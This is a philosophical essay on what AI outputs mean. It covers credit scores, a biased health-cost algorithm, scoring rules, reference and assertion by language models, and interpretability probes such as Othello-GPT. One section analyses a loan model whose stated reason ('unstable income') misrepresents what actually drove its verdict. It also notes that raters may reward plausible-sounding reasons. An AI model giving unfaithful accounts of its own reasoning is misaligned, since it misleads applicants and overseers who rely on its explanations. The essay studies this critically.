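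If the labels behind Lucie's score recorded repayments, her 550 is a prediction about repayment. If the bank had no repayment records and used its loan officers' old decisions as labels, the 550 is a prediction about whether the officers would have turned her away. Networks trained on the two kinds of label might give every applicant the same score, so Lucie would have to find out where the labels came from to know what her score predicts.

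If the labels recorded repayments, anchoring also rules out reading a low score as "defaulter or newcomer", even if low scores closely match that combined group. The score is therefore wrong about Lucie, who pays reliably.

Labels still leave some ambiguity. A gold ring is also a yellow thing and a metal thing, and pointing at it doesn't show which of these a new word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Training files are better than pointing because they include contrasting cases. Borrowers who repaid and borrowers who didn't are all human beings who borrowed money, so a low score can't just mean that. But suppose everyone who failed to repay also lost the bank money, and nobody else did. The labels then couldn't show whether the score was about failing to repay or losing the bank money. The ambiguity matters mainly when the bank meets a borrower who does one without the other.

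So far this explains only the "high risk" part of the claim that Lucie is a high risk. *Making AI Intelligible* uses other theories for the rest, and Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, describes the book's wide range of philosophical frameworks. To explain why the score is about Lucie, Cappelen and Dever adapt Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but it now names the island because most of the information people associate with the name comes from there. Most of the information in Lucie's file comes from Lucie, so the score is about her even if a clerk has added one of somebody else's payments. Cappelen and Dever also need to explain predication, or why the output attributes high risk to Lucie instead of merely listing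 a person and a property. For this they use teleosemantics, which explains content by function. In the usual biological version, a state's function is what led evolution to preserve it. Training can take evolution's place here because it kept the weights that produced the right label for the right file.

### Choosing the theory that gives people the most knowledge

The human parts can be removed from a theory of meaning in many ways, and the resulting theories sometimes give the same score different meanings. Cappelen and Dever choose between them by adapting a principle from Timothy Williamson. Philosophers had long said that a good interpretation of a speaker makes most of the speaker's beliefs true. Williamson proposed maximizing knowledge instead of truth. In Cappelen and Dever's version, we should prefer the theory of meaning that lets the people interpreting the system come to know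 the most. They can use this principle without deciding whether SmartCredit itself knows anything.

The difference between truth and knowledge matters when a score matches something by luck. Suppose that of the people with low scores, 90% fail to repay and 97% happen to have an even number of letters in their surnames. SmartCredit never receives the surnames. Reading a low score as "has an even-length surname" would make more of the scores true, but nobody could learn anything about surnames from them, because the match is an accident and probably won't hold for the next thousand applicants. The connection with repayment is more than luck, because training adjusted the weights to produce it.

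The principle is good at ruling out silly interpretations but much less helpful for choosing between sensible ones, especially when one is more reliable and another is more informative. Suppose 60 of 100 people with low scores would default, and 95 either would default or have recently arrived in the country. Reading a low score as "will default" would be wrong for 40 people, and reading it as "will default or arrived recently" would be wrong for only five. But the bank already has everyone's date of arrival, so it learns very little from the safer reading. It might do best to read the score as a 60% chance of default, which is both informative and accurate for the group as a whole. Comparing readings is still hard because there is no agreed unit for amounts of knowledge, and the bank and Lucie want to know different things.

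### When the training labels are wrong or the cases are invented

Real training data contain some wrong labels, and *Making AI Intelligible* considers how these affect what an output means. A few random errors are probably harmless. Kripke allowed that some of the original samples of gold might have been something else, as long as nearly all of them were gold. Similarly, if a clerk marked 20 of 1,000 reliable borrowers as defaulters by mistake, the score would still be about repayment. If the clerk had labelled every borrower by tossing a coin, the score would not be about anything. The point between these cases at which the score loses its meaning is unclear, but many ordinary words are vague in the same way.

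Errors with a pattern are more troubling. Suppose an old computer system recorded everyone without a domestic credit history as a defaulter, and the 3% of labels that are wrong all belong to newcomers. SmartCredit will learn this pattern and give Lucie a low score. We could say that the score is about repayment and is wrong about Lucie, or that it is about who the old system recorded as defaulters and is right about her.

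It makes sense to ask what the engineers would do if they discovered the problem. If they would be embarrassed and correct the files, they were using the labels to record repayment, and the score for Lucie is a mistake. This brings human intentions back into the theory, but they are intentions the engineers really have.

Cappelen and Dever also consider training on invented cases, which a bank might use because its real files are confidential. An invented borrower has never failed to pay anything, so the files contain no real examples that could give the score its meaning. The meaning might come instead from the engineers, who already had a concept of high risk and used it to label each imaginary person. The score would then be about real risk, but only as reliable as the engineers' opinions. If they believed that the self-employed rarely repay and labelled the files accordingly, SmartCredit's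 scores would reflect that belief. Lucie should therefore ask whether anyone has checked the scores against real borrowers, because a score with a clear meaning can still be a bad reason to refuse her.

### A health score that predicted costs

The labels can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra care. They cite industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools of this class to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, one health system automatically qualified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care programme and had a referral process for those above the 55th.

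At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients the program classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

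The program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020) add in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that a dataset is generally compatible with several accounts of what caused it. A low bill, for example, might come from good health or from difficulty getting an appointment, so researchers also need experiments or expert knowledge to tell which. SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, explain that testing the program against its own labels would not have revealed the problem, because it predicted costs accurately for both groups.

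Whether the score was about costs or need depends on what gave it its meaning. The engineers trained it on costs, and they would not have regarded the cost labels as clerical errors. If training determines the score's meaning, it was about costs and was largely right about Black patients, and the health systems were wrong to treat it as a measure of need. But the health systems used it to find people who needed care. A philosopher who follows Burge might say that this community of users gave the score its meaning, in which case it was about need and was wrong about a great many Black patients. An externalist can take either side, because training and use are both outside the network.

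The principle of maximizing knowledge favours reading the score as a prediction of cost, since doctors could use it to learn what a patient would probably cost, but it would often mislead them about how ill the patient was. This reading also explains the failure better, because the program predicted cost well but people used it to judge illness. The developer still deserves some of the blame if it sold the score as a way to find patients in need.

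Fixing the program did not require settling this. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on new labels that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that the new labels reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives 84%.

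Repayment records could mislead a bank in the same way. Suppose Lucie's bank used to charge newcomers a higher interest rate. They would have missed more payments than other people with the same income, and the bank would have recorded this accurately. SmartCredit might then correctly predict that Lucie would default at the higher rate, even though she could easily afford the mortgage at the ordinary rate.

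### Whether the penalty for mistakes affects the meaning

When a network outputs a probability, engineers train it using a measure of error called a scoring rule. Cappelen and Dever compare two common scoring rules and suggest that the choice between them can affect which property an output is anchored to.

Suppose an applicant is high-risk, but the network gives a probability of only 0.01 that she is. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for the possible answers. The network should have given 1 to "high-risk" and 0 to "not high-risk", but it gave 0.01 and 0.99, so the penalty is 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.9602. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability given to the right answer, so the penalty in base 10 is −log 0.01 = 2. If the network had given 0.001 instead, the Brier penalty would rise only to 1.9960, but the logarithmic penalty would rise to 3. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 2, whereas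 the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

A network trained with the logarithmic rule therefore has much more to lose by being confidently wrong. It is tempting to infer that the two rules teach networks to look for different things, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people with certain figures are high-risk, and the network gives each of them the probability *q*. The average penalties are

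$$B(q) = 2p(1-q)^2 + 2(1-p)q^2$$

$$L(q) = -p\log_{10} q - (1-p)\log_{10}(1-q)$$

The rate of change of *B* is 4(*q* − *p*), and that of *L* is proportional to (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). Both rates are negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so both penalties are lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 30% of these people are high-risk, the best output under either rule is 0.3. A network flexible enough to give the right probability for every kind of applicant would produce the same outputs whichever rule the engineers used.

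The rules can lead to different outputs when the network can't fit the data. Suppose 10% of people with one missed payment are high-risk, and 60% of those with two, and the files contain equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the network is so simple that it has to give people with two missed payments exactly double the probability it gives the others. Its best probabilities are then 26% and 52% under the Brier rule, and 25% and 50% under the logarithmic rule. If the bank refuses anyone whose probability is above 50%, it will refuse people with two missed payments under the Brier rule but lend to them under the logarithmic rule.

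Even here, the two networks' outputs seem to be about the same property. The right answers are 10% and 60% for both networks, though each gets them wrong differently. Someone who wanted to know how SmartCredit is likely to go wrong should ask about the scoring rule, but they would learn little from it about what the score means.

Other changes to the penalty do support Cappelen and Dever's suggestion. Suppose the engineers multiply the penalty by five for people who default, because defaults are expensive. For a group in which 10% default, the best output is 36%, since 5 × 0.1 / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. Making the network more flexible would not bring its output back to 10%, because the output now reflects the cost of default as well as its probability.

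### When retraining changes the meaning

Banks retrain their models, and the aim of training may change. *Making AI Intelligible* describes a system whose low scores at first pick out people who will default. After further training, they pick out people whose default would be costly, and later still whatever is bad for the bank's overall health, though the output looks the same throughout.

Suppose Lucie has a 4% chance of defaulting, but house prices in her town are falling and the bank would lose €60,000 if she defaulted. Her brother has a 10% chance, and the bank would lose €5,000. At first, SmartCredit gives Lucie the better score. Once it has learned to identify costly defaults, it gives her the worse one, because her expected loss is €2,400 and his is €500. Eventually it might give both low scores because the bank already has too many mortgages in their town.

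| What a low score picks out | Why Lucie might get one | What she could usefully say |
|---|---|---|
| People who will default | She has missed payments | The payments were never due |
| People whose default would be costly | Her house may lose value | The valuation is too low |
| Loans that are bad for the bank as a whole | The bank lends too much in her town | Very little, and she should try another bank |

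If the employee at the counter still has the old handbook, he will tell Lucie in all three cases that she is a high credit risk. In the last case, this would be false, and she might believe it.

It is hard to say exactly when the meaning changes. Evans's theory of names allows gradual change, as with "Madagascar", and a score's meaning could also shift gradually as new training outweighs the old. Another externalist could reply that the score keeps its old meaning because the bank's employees still use it to mean that someone will default. On this view, the score would be getting less accurate at predicting default.

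Cappelen and Dever raise the same issue with a cancer detector whose flags gradually stop tracking cancer. Suppose that, of every 100 scans the detector flags in its first year, 90 show cancer. After some years of retraining, only 40 do, but 95 show inflammation. The manufacturer could call it a bad cancer detector or an excellent inflammation detector. The principle of maximizing knowledge seems to favour the second description, because doctors could learn more from the flags by reading them as signs of inflammation. But until someone tells the doctors about the change, they will keep diagnosing flagged patients with cancer, and the manufacturer could not excuse the misdiagnoses by saying that a flag now means inflammation.

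A bank can avoid most of this trouble by recording, for each version of SmartCredit, what the labels were and how the engineers penalized mistakes, and by updating the handbook whenever either changes. It can do this without deciding which externalist is right.

### Treating the score as evidence without content

All these puzzles disappear if the score has no content. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age, but the tree isn't making a claim about it. In the same way, a low score might not mean that someone will default, even if it is good evidence that they will. The bank would then be the one claiming that Lucie is a high risk. *Making AI Intelligible* includes an imagined debate with a sceptic who sees no need for a philosophical theory of what AI systems mean, and later returns to the idea that their outputs are only evidence.

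The view has a lot in its favour. It doesn't require anyone to find a substitute for the intentions that SmartCredit lacks, and it exposes a weakness in the principle of maximizing knowledge. If 90% of people with low scores default, a bank that knows this figure can learn from Lucie's low score that she will probably default, even if the score means nothing. The bank gets this knowledge from the score's reliability, so it is unclear what the score's meaning adds.

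The view gives up the idea that the score itself can be wrong. If a tree grows two rings in a strange year, the rings are misleading, but the tree hasn't made an error. Likewise, a score of 550 for a reliable payer would be misleading evidence, and the only mistake would be the bank's. Some people will find this strange, since engineers spend much of their time reducing what they call the network's errors. A defender of the view can answer that an "error" in training is only a difference between two numbers.

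Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of a stop sign, which is painted metal and has no mind. A visitor from a country without cars could notice that vehicles usually slow down near one and treat it purely as evidence. The visitor would predict the traffic quite well but would not know that the sign means drivers must stop, so they could not understand why the police had pulled someone over for ignoring it. Something can therefore be useful evidence and also have content, even though it understands nothing.

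This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only minds can produce things with meaning. It is less effective against someone who accepts that the score has a meaning but thinks the bank gave it that meaning, not the training. Stop signs get their meaning from the people who make and obey them. Likewise, a thermometer reading of 39 means 39 degrees, and can be wrong, because the manufacturer printed a scale on the thermometer. On this view, the 550 means that Lucie is a high risk because the bank adopted a handbook that lists it that way. If the handbook had listed 550 as "left-handed", the score would have meant that Lucie was left-handed and been worthless to the bank.

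For SmartCredit, this intermediate view seems the most plausible. It allows the score to be wrong, and it makes the bank responsible for the words it attaches to the number. Much of what Cappelen and Dever say about anchoring is still useful, because even if the history of the labels doesn't create the score's meaning, it is usually the best guide to whether the bank's words are justified. The American health systems could have discovered this by checking what their program's labels recorded.

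In his review of *Making AI Intelligible*, Nikhil Mahant identifies the book's "essential premise" as the claim that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements. This premise is open to challenge for credit scores. A score of 550 seems to mean what a loan officer means by "high risk" mostly because the bank has printed those words next to it. Without them, it would look like any other number. A system that writes "Lucie is a high credit risk" gives this impression without an added label, so it is harder to believe that its output is only evidence of her credit risk and not a statement about it.

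## Working out what a language model's sentences mean

Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, which reads Lucie's application and writes, "The applicant is high risk because her income is unstable." Anyone can read this output without looking it up in a handbook, and Lucie may feel that she finally has her answer.

She should still ask three separate questions about it. Do the words refer to anything, so that "income" refers to income and "the applicant" refers to her? Could the whole sentence be true or false? And does anyone assert it, vouching for its truth and having to answer for it if it is wrong? An actor who shouts "The bank is on fire!" on stage uses words that refer and says something false, but he asserts nothing, so nobody would accuse him of lying.

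### Words learned from other words

Engineers train a language model mainly to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means. They take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and the text contains only the expressions. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. The octopus can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks one of the people and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

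Language models now answer questions like hers sensibly, so the example no longer holds as a prediction, but the underlying puzzle is harder to dismiss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces it to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a system that knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word it looks up leads only to more words. Similarly, the bank's model may have learned from thousands of loan letters that "unstable" often follows "income is", but it has no experience of being paid.

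Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the model's words may already be connected to the world. Suppose some ants at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student texts you the same sentence after reading an unreliable article. Gödel proved it, so the student has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. The student's word "Peano" refers to Peano because its history of use leads back to him, as in Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's word "income" could refer to income for the same reason.

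This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They asked whether a model can learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words do refer. A model's word "income" might refer to income even though the model has no idea what income is. For its words to refer, the model may have to belong to our linguistic community, and it may need at least a minimal intention to use words as that community does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to show that it meets these conditions, but they warn against asking more of a model than of a child.

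### Photocopies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first try to explain what a language model's sentences mean without assuming that the model has intentions. If a page of a biography falls into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. The word on the copy gets its meaning from the biographer's use of it, so the photocopier doesn't need a mind.

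The obvious difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a library. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like a sand dune that looked like writing. The second takes that sentence from the library and swaps in another name. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models similarly preserve a more general property, intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. On this account, the sentence about Lucie can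 mean what it seems to mean even if it is false.

Newly introduced names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person, and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Marion Starlight is plausibly Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy.

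A lender could meet the same problem. Suppose the model writes that Lucie's finances show "harvest drift" and that this makes her high risk. No loan officer has ever used the phrase. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such a name its reference, and they have a doubt about each:

- **The people who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without such ratings seem able to use new names too.
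- **The people who built it.** Another team could have built an identical model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one model's words had meaning.
- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random generator could have produced the same prompt by luck.
- **The reader.** A reader can find meaning in marks left by the wind.

Lederman and Mahowald then consider whether the model itself intended the name to refer. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that someone who gives this theory any credence should count the Marion Starlight case as some evidence that models have intentions. The bank doesn't need to settle this question, because it can refuse to send letters containing terms that nobody has defined.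 If "harvest drift" just means income that rises every autumn, the bank can use those words instead, since they have their own histories of use.

### What fixes "her" and "high"

History is less help with some ordinary words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They also discuss "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm. This is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the comparison is with people in general. They argue that in both cases the speaker's intention determines what the sentence means.

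The lender's sentence has the same gaps. If Lucie's sister is her guarantor, "her income" could be either woman's. "High risk" could mean high for a mortgage applicant or high for a bank customer, and people have long used the phrase both ways. A loan officer who wrote the sentence would know which he meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a language model has no such intentions, so there is no fact about what it said. They extend this to words in general, since even "boot" means different things in British and Canadian English, and its meaning depends on which one the speaker is using. On their view, when we read a model's output, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that we can learn from it.

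The weakest part of their case is the claim that models couldn't have even implicit intentions. They point out that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, for the animal and for the sports equipment. This is true of the initial vector, but the model's later layers adjust it to the surrounding text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that models keep track of things under many descriptions. One pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is more than a record of which strings go together, though it isn't an intention to refer.

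Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has English grammar but very different meanings. A model trained on its writing would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But the imagined language is just as intelligible to its speakers. A photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. Like the example of the soil scientists' network that shared SmartCredit's weights, this one seems to show only that the meaning isn't inside the machine.

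A more recent paper, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), defends the opposite conclusion and discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they didn't mean. Such slips are a problem for anyone who gives speakers' intentions too large a role in determining meaning. If a surgeon writes "left kidney" while thinking of the right one, her note still refers to the left one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that she at least meant to write English, and they agree that convention limits what a speaker can mean.

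The bank has an easier solution, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to proposing. They say that a model's "tall" is indeterminate unless it takes its meaning from the user's prompt. The bank writes the prompt here, so it can state that "the applicant" and "her" always mean the person named on the first page, and that "high risk" means a chance of default above 10% within five years. The sentence then makes a claim that someone could check. Without such instructions, Lucie and the bank could disagree about whether 7% is high, and there might be no right answer.

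### What the training rewarded

A sentence that can be true needs some standard by which it can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for one in the way engineers train language models. They first distinguish several things people call grounding, such as linking words to images, to other words or to entries in a database. None of these solves Harnad's dictionary problem, because each connects one representation with another. Showing the model photographs of payslips would therefore not be enough, and it isn't necessary either. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others.

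On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Human writing carries plenty of information about the world. It is harder to show that a model's internal states have the function of carrying that information, because predicting text only sets a standard for the right next word. But engineers usually train a chatbot further, by having people compare pairs of answers and making the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer accurate answers, this training selects internal states that help the model get the world right. A false answer then fails to meet a standard outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that prediction alone can sometimes have this effect. They don't claim that models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

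If this is right, the bank should find out what the judges were rewarding. If they checked each letter against the applicant's file and marked down mistakes, the states behind "her income is unstable" would have the function of tracking unstable incomes. If they instead preferred letters that customers accepted without complaint, those states might have the function of keeping customers quiet, even though the letter could be word for word the same.

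### True of Lucie and false of the model

Suppose Lucie is a freelance translator who earns between €1,800 and €4,600 a month. Suppose also that her unstable income raises her chance of defaulting enough to make her high risk under the bank's definition. Then the model's sentence is true if we read it as a claim about Lucie.

The bank's engineers now change her application one item at a time to see which items affect the model's verdict. When they give her a steady income of €3,200 a month, the model still rates her high risk. When they change her arrival in the country to ten years earlier, it rates her low risk.

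The word "because" makes this easy to miss. It introduces a cause in "the lake froze because the temperature fell", but in "he must be out, because his car has gone" it introduces the speaker's grounds for thinking he is out. Lucie naturally reads her letter in the second way, as telling her why the model judged her as it did. On that reading the sentence is false, although every word in it has its usual English meaning.

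Externalism helps explain this gap. If "income" gets its meaning from generations of people talking about their earnings, we can't infer from that meaning which activations produced the word in Lucie's letter. Further training may not help. Judges can check a letter against Lucie's file but normally can't see what produced the verdict, so they may reward any reason that fits the file. The model could also produce the phrase "unstable income" because refusal letters often mention it.

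The sentence can also be false about Lucie but accurate about the model's grounds. Suppose she has a steady salary, but a clerk left a zero off one month's pay and the model relied on the apparent drop. Her payslips would get that refusal overturned. They would not help the freelance Lucie, whom the model marked down for arriving recently, even though her letter reads exactly the same. Experiments are needed to find out how often models' explanations of themselves are faithful.

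### Who answers for the sentence

Cappelen and Dever now think the model could vouch for its own words. In 2024 they explored the possibility that AI systems have contents alien to ours. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes them, they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", one that knows and believes things, has desires, and uses language to express these states. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes to them together. If they are right, the bank's model may believe that Lucie is high risk and tell her so. The reason it gives could still be mistaken, since loan officers also have beliefs and are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

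The usual philosophical accounts of assertion are hard to apply to a machine. *Making AI Intelligible* lists several rules that philosophers have proposed, such as asserting only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. A system that was always right would conform to the first rule without necessarily following it. Other philosophers treat assertion as a kind of commitment, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that a more abstract notion could fit AI systems.

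Whether a language model can make assertions may not matter to its audience. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the objection that asserting something involves deciding to say it, which a language model may be unable to do. We could then call its output "quasi-assertion", but this wouldn't show that people learn from it differently. The paper uses the example of an airport loudspeaker to suggest that if an employee's announcement is an assertion, so is the same announcement from a computer. In both cases, a passenger who hears that her gate has changed will find her plane, but she can also complain to the airport if the announcement is wrong. The example suggests that nobody has to be thinking of the words as they are spoken, but it gives us no reason to think that there can be assertion without someone who is answerable for them.

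According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn hold that a system can assert things only if the people it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. Those people have to keep track of its credibility, and the system has to have interests. To have interests, it probably has to be conscious or to have "cared about some properties of itself or its environment". Butlin and Viebahn discuss a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. Pressing the button might lead to better readings, but the thermometer has no interests to harm. Retraining the bank's model after a bad letter looks much the same, unless Cappelen and Dever are right that the model has desires.

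There is also a practical reason not to treat the letter as the model's commitment. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and as Hattiangadi and Schoubye note, they can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. Suppose the bank runs Lucie's application ten times and gets "unstable income" seven times and "short credit history" three times. If an officer did this, we would ask him which reason he stood by and hold him to it, but if we asked the model, its answer would be another partly random output.

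The bank can take responsibility for the sentence, since it has a reputation and money to lose and can correct its decision. Banks already do this with form letters, but somebody at the bank has approved every sentence in those, and Lucie may be the first person to read what the model wrote. The bank could adopt all such letters in advance, without knowing what they will say, or it could have an employee check each one before it goes out. The employee can compare "her income is unstable" with the payslips, and "high risk" with the bank's definition and its repayment records. To confirm the "because", the bank has to test what changes the model's verdict, as its engineers did with the arrival date. Until then, it can tell Lucie that her income is unstable and that it has refused her, but it can't honestly say it refused her for that reason.

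## Finding out what a model's internal states represent

The engineers changed the arrival date on Lucie's application and learned that the verdict depends on the date, but not how the model uses it. The model might use the date to classify her as a newcomer, or to calculate how long she has had to build up a credit history. In the second case, records from her old bank abroad could help her. Either use would explain the changed verdict, so someone has to examine what the model computes between receiving the application and producing the verdict to tell which is right.

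In *Making AI Intelligible*, Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the SmartCredit network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole gives the bank any information. The bank may be right about the single neuron, but a pattern across many neurons could still represent something about Lucie, and researchers have developed ways to check.

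### Testing for a representation

Suppose an engineer claims that SmartCredit has a "newcomer feature". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what the engineer would have to show. She wrote about language models, but her conditions fit other networks too. The vehicle she has in mind is a pattern of activations, meaning the lists of numbers that appear at one place in the network across all the inputs. One list alone conveys nothing, much as a single flag signal conveys nothing to someone who doesn't know the code. The pattern represents a property if:

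- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task;
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

Researchers usually test the first condition with a probe, a small second model that they train to predict a property from the activations. The engineer could record SmartCredit's activations for thousands of old applications, note which applicants were newcomers, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The amount of information that the activations *h* carry about the property *Z* is

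$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If half the applicants are newcomers, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that is 90% confident in each answer, and right 90% of the time, leaves about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53.

Many philosophers think that representing something consists at least partly in carrying information about it, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that this would explain why probes are relevant. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state carries the information that Lucie is a newcomer only if she is one, so it could never be mistaken. Harding's measure allows for mistakes, because a pattern can be informative across thousands of applicants and still mislead about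 one of them.

A probe can successfully predict a property that the network never calculates, because activations preserve much of the input and a powerful probe can do the calculation itself. If SmartCredit's middle layers preserve Lucie's date of birth, a probe could learn to predict her star sign. Researchers therefore often use linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

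Even with a simple probe, the engineer has to show that SmartCredit uses the information. Harding's test is to change the activations so that every plausible probe gets worse at telling whether Lucie is a newcomer, while leaving everything else about her as it was. If the output gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. Harding discusses a language model continuing "the man with the children". If the change lowers the probability of "is" from 99% to 50% and gives "are" the other 50%, the model was probably using the fact that the subject is singular. If the model switches to "was", the change has disturbed something else.

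Leaving everything else alone is difficult, because the same activations carry information about many properties. An engineer who removes all the information about recent arrival may also remove information about the length of Lucie's credit history. Harding accepts that when nobody can separate two properties in this way, there may be no fact about which of them the pattern represents.

Activation patching is another kind of intervention. The engineer runs the network on Lucie's application and on a copy with an earlier arrival date, then replaces the activations at one place in the first run with those from the second. If her score rises, the information that made the difference passes through that place. Harding points out that this assumes the network represented the second application correctly, since otherwise the engineer has only replaced one mistake with another.

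Her third condition concerns such mistakes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations towards "noun" and see whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical. The same test would work for an applicant who was born in the country but has only just opened a bank account. If SmartCredit gives him a low score, and correcting the newcomer pattern raises it, then the network had misrepresented him. If the correction makes no difference, something else caused the low score.

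*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. A network could represent Lucie's debts correctly and still give her a bad score because later layers processed that information badly. This is a fair objection to including misrepresentation in a test for whether a representation exists. But misrepresentation still matters to Lucie in practice, because she wants to know whether the model got a fact about her wrong or drew a bad conclusion from the right facts.

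Probes can only find properties that somebody has thought of, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list of properties to look for. These are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few patterns from a very large stock. Researchers then try to name each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method suits the hypothesis that networks spread many features over the same units, as directions nearly at right angles to each other, which keeps interference low. But Williams and colleagues report that researchers get more or fewer features depending on the settings they choose, and have no principled way to decide between the results. With one setting, an autoencoder might find a single pattern for debt in SmartCredit, and with another it might find separate patterns for card debt and student loans. Mallory, in *Formats of representation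 in large language models*, adds that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, so no single method may find them all. These are good reasons to treat whatever an autoencoder finds as a candidate that still has to pass Harding's tests.

### A network that learned Othello

Researchers have carried out most of this procedure on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

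In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. When they removed every game that began with one of the opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model could not simply have memorised the games.

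They then used probes to predict from the activations whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, their error was about 25%, which suggests that the low error depended on what the trained network had learned, and not just on the probe's own computation.

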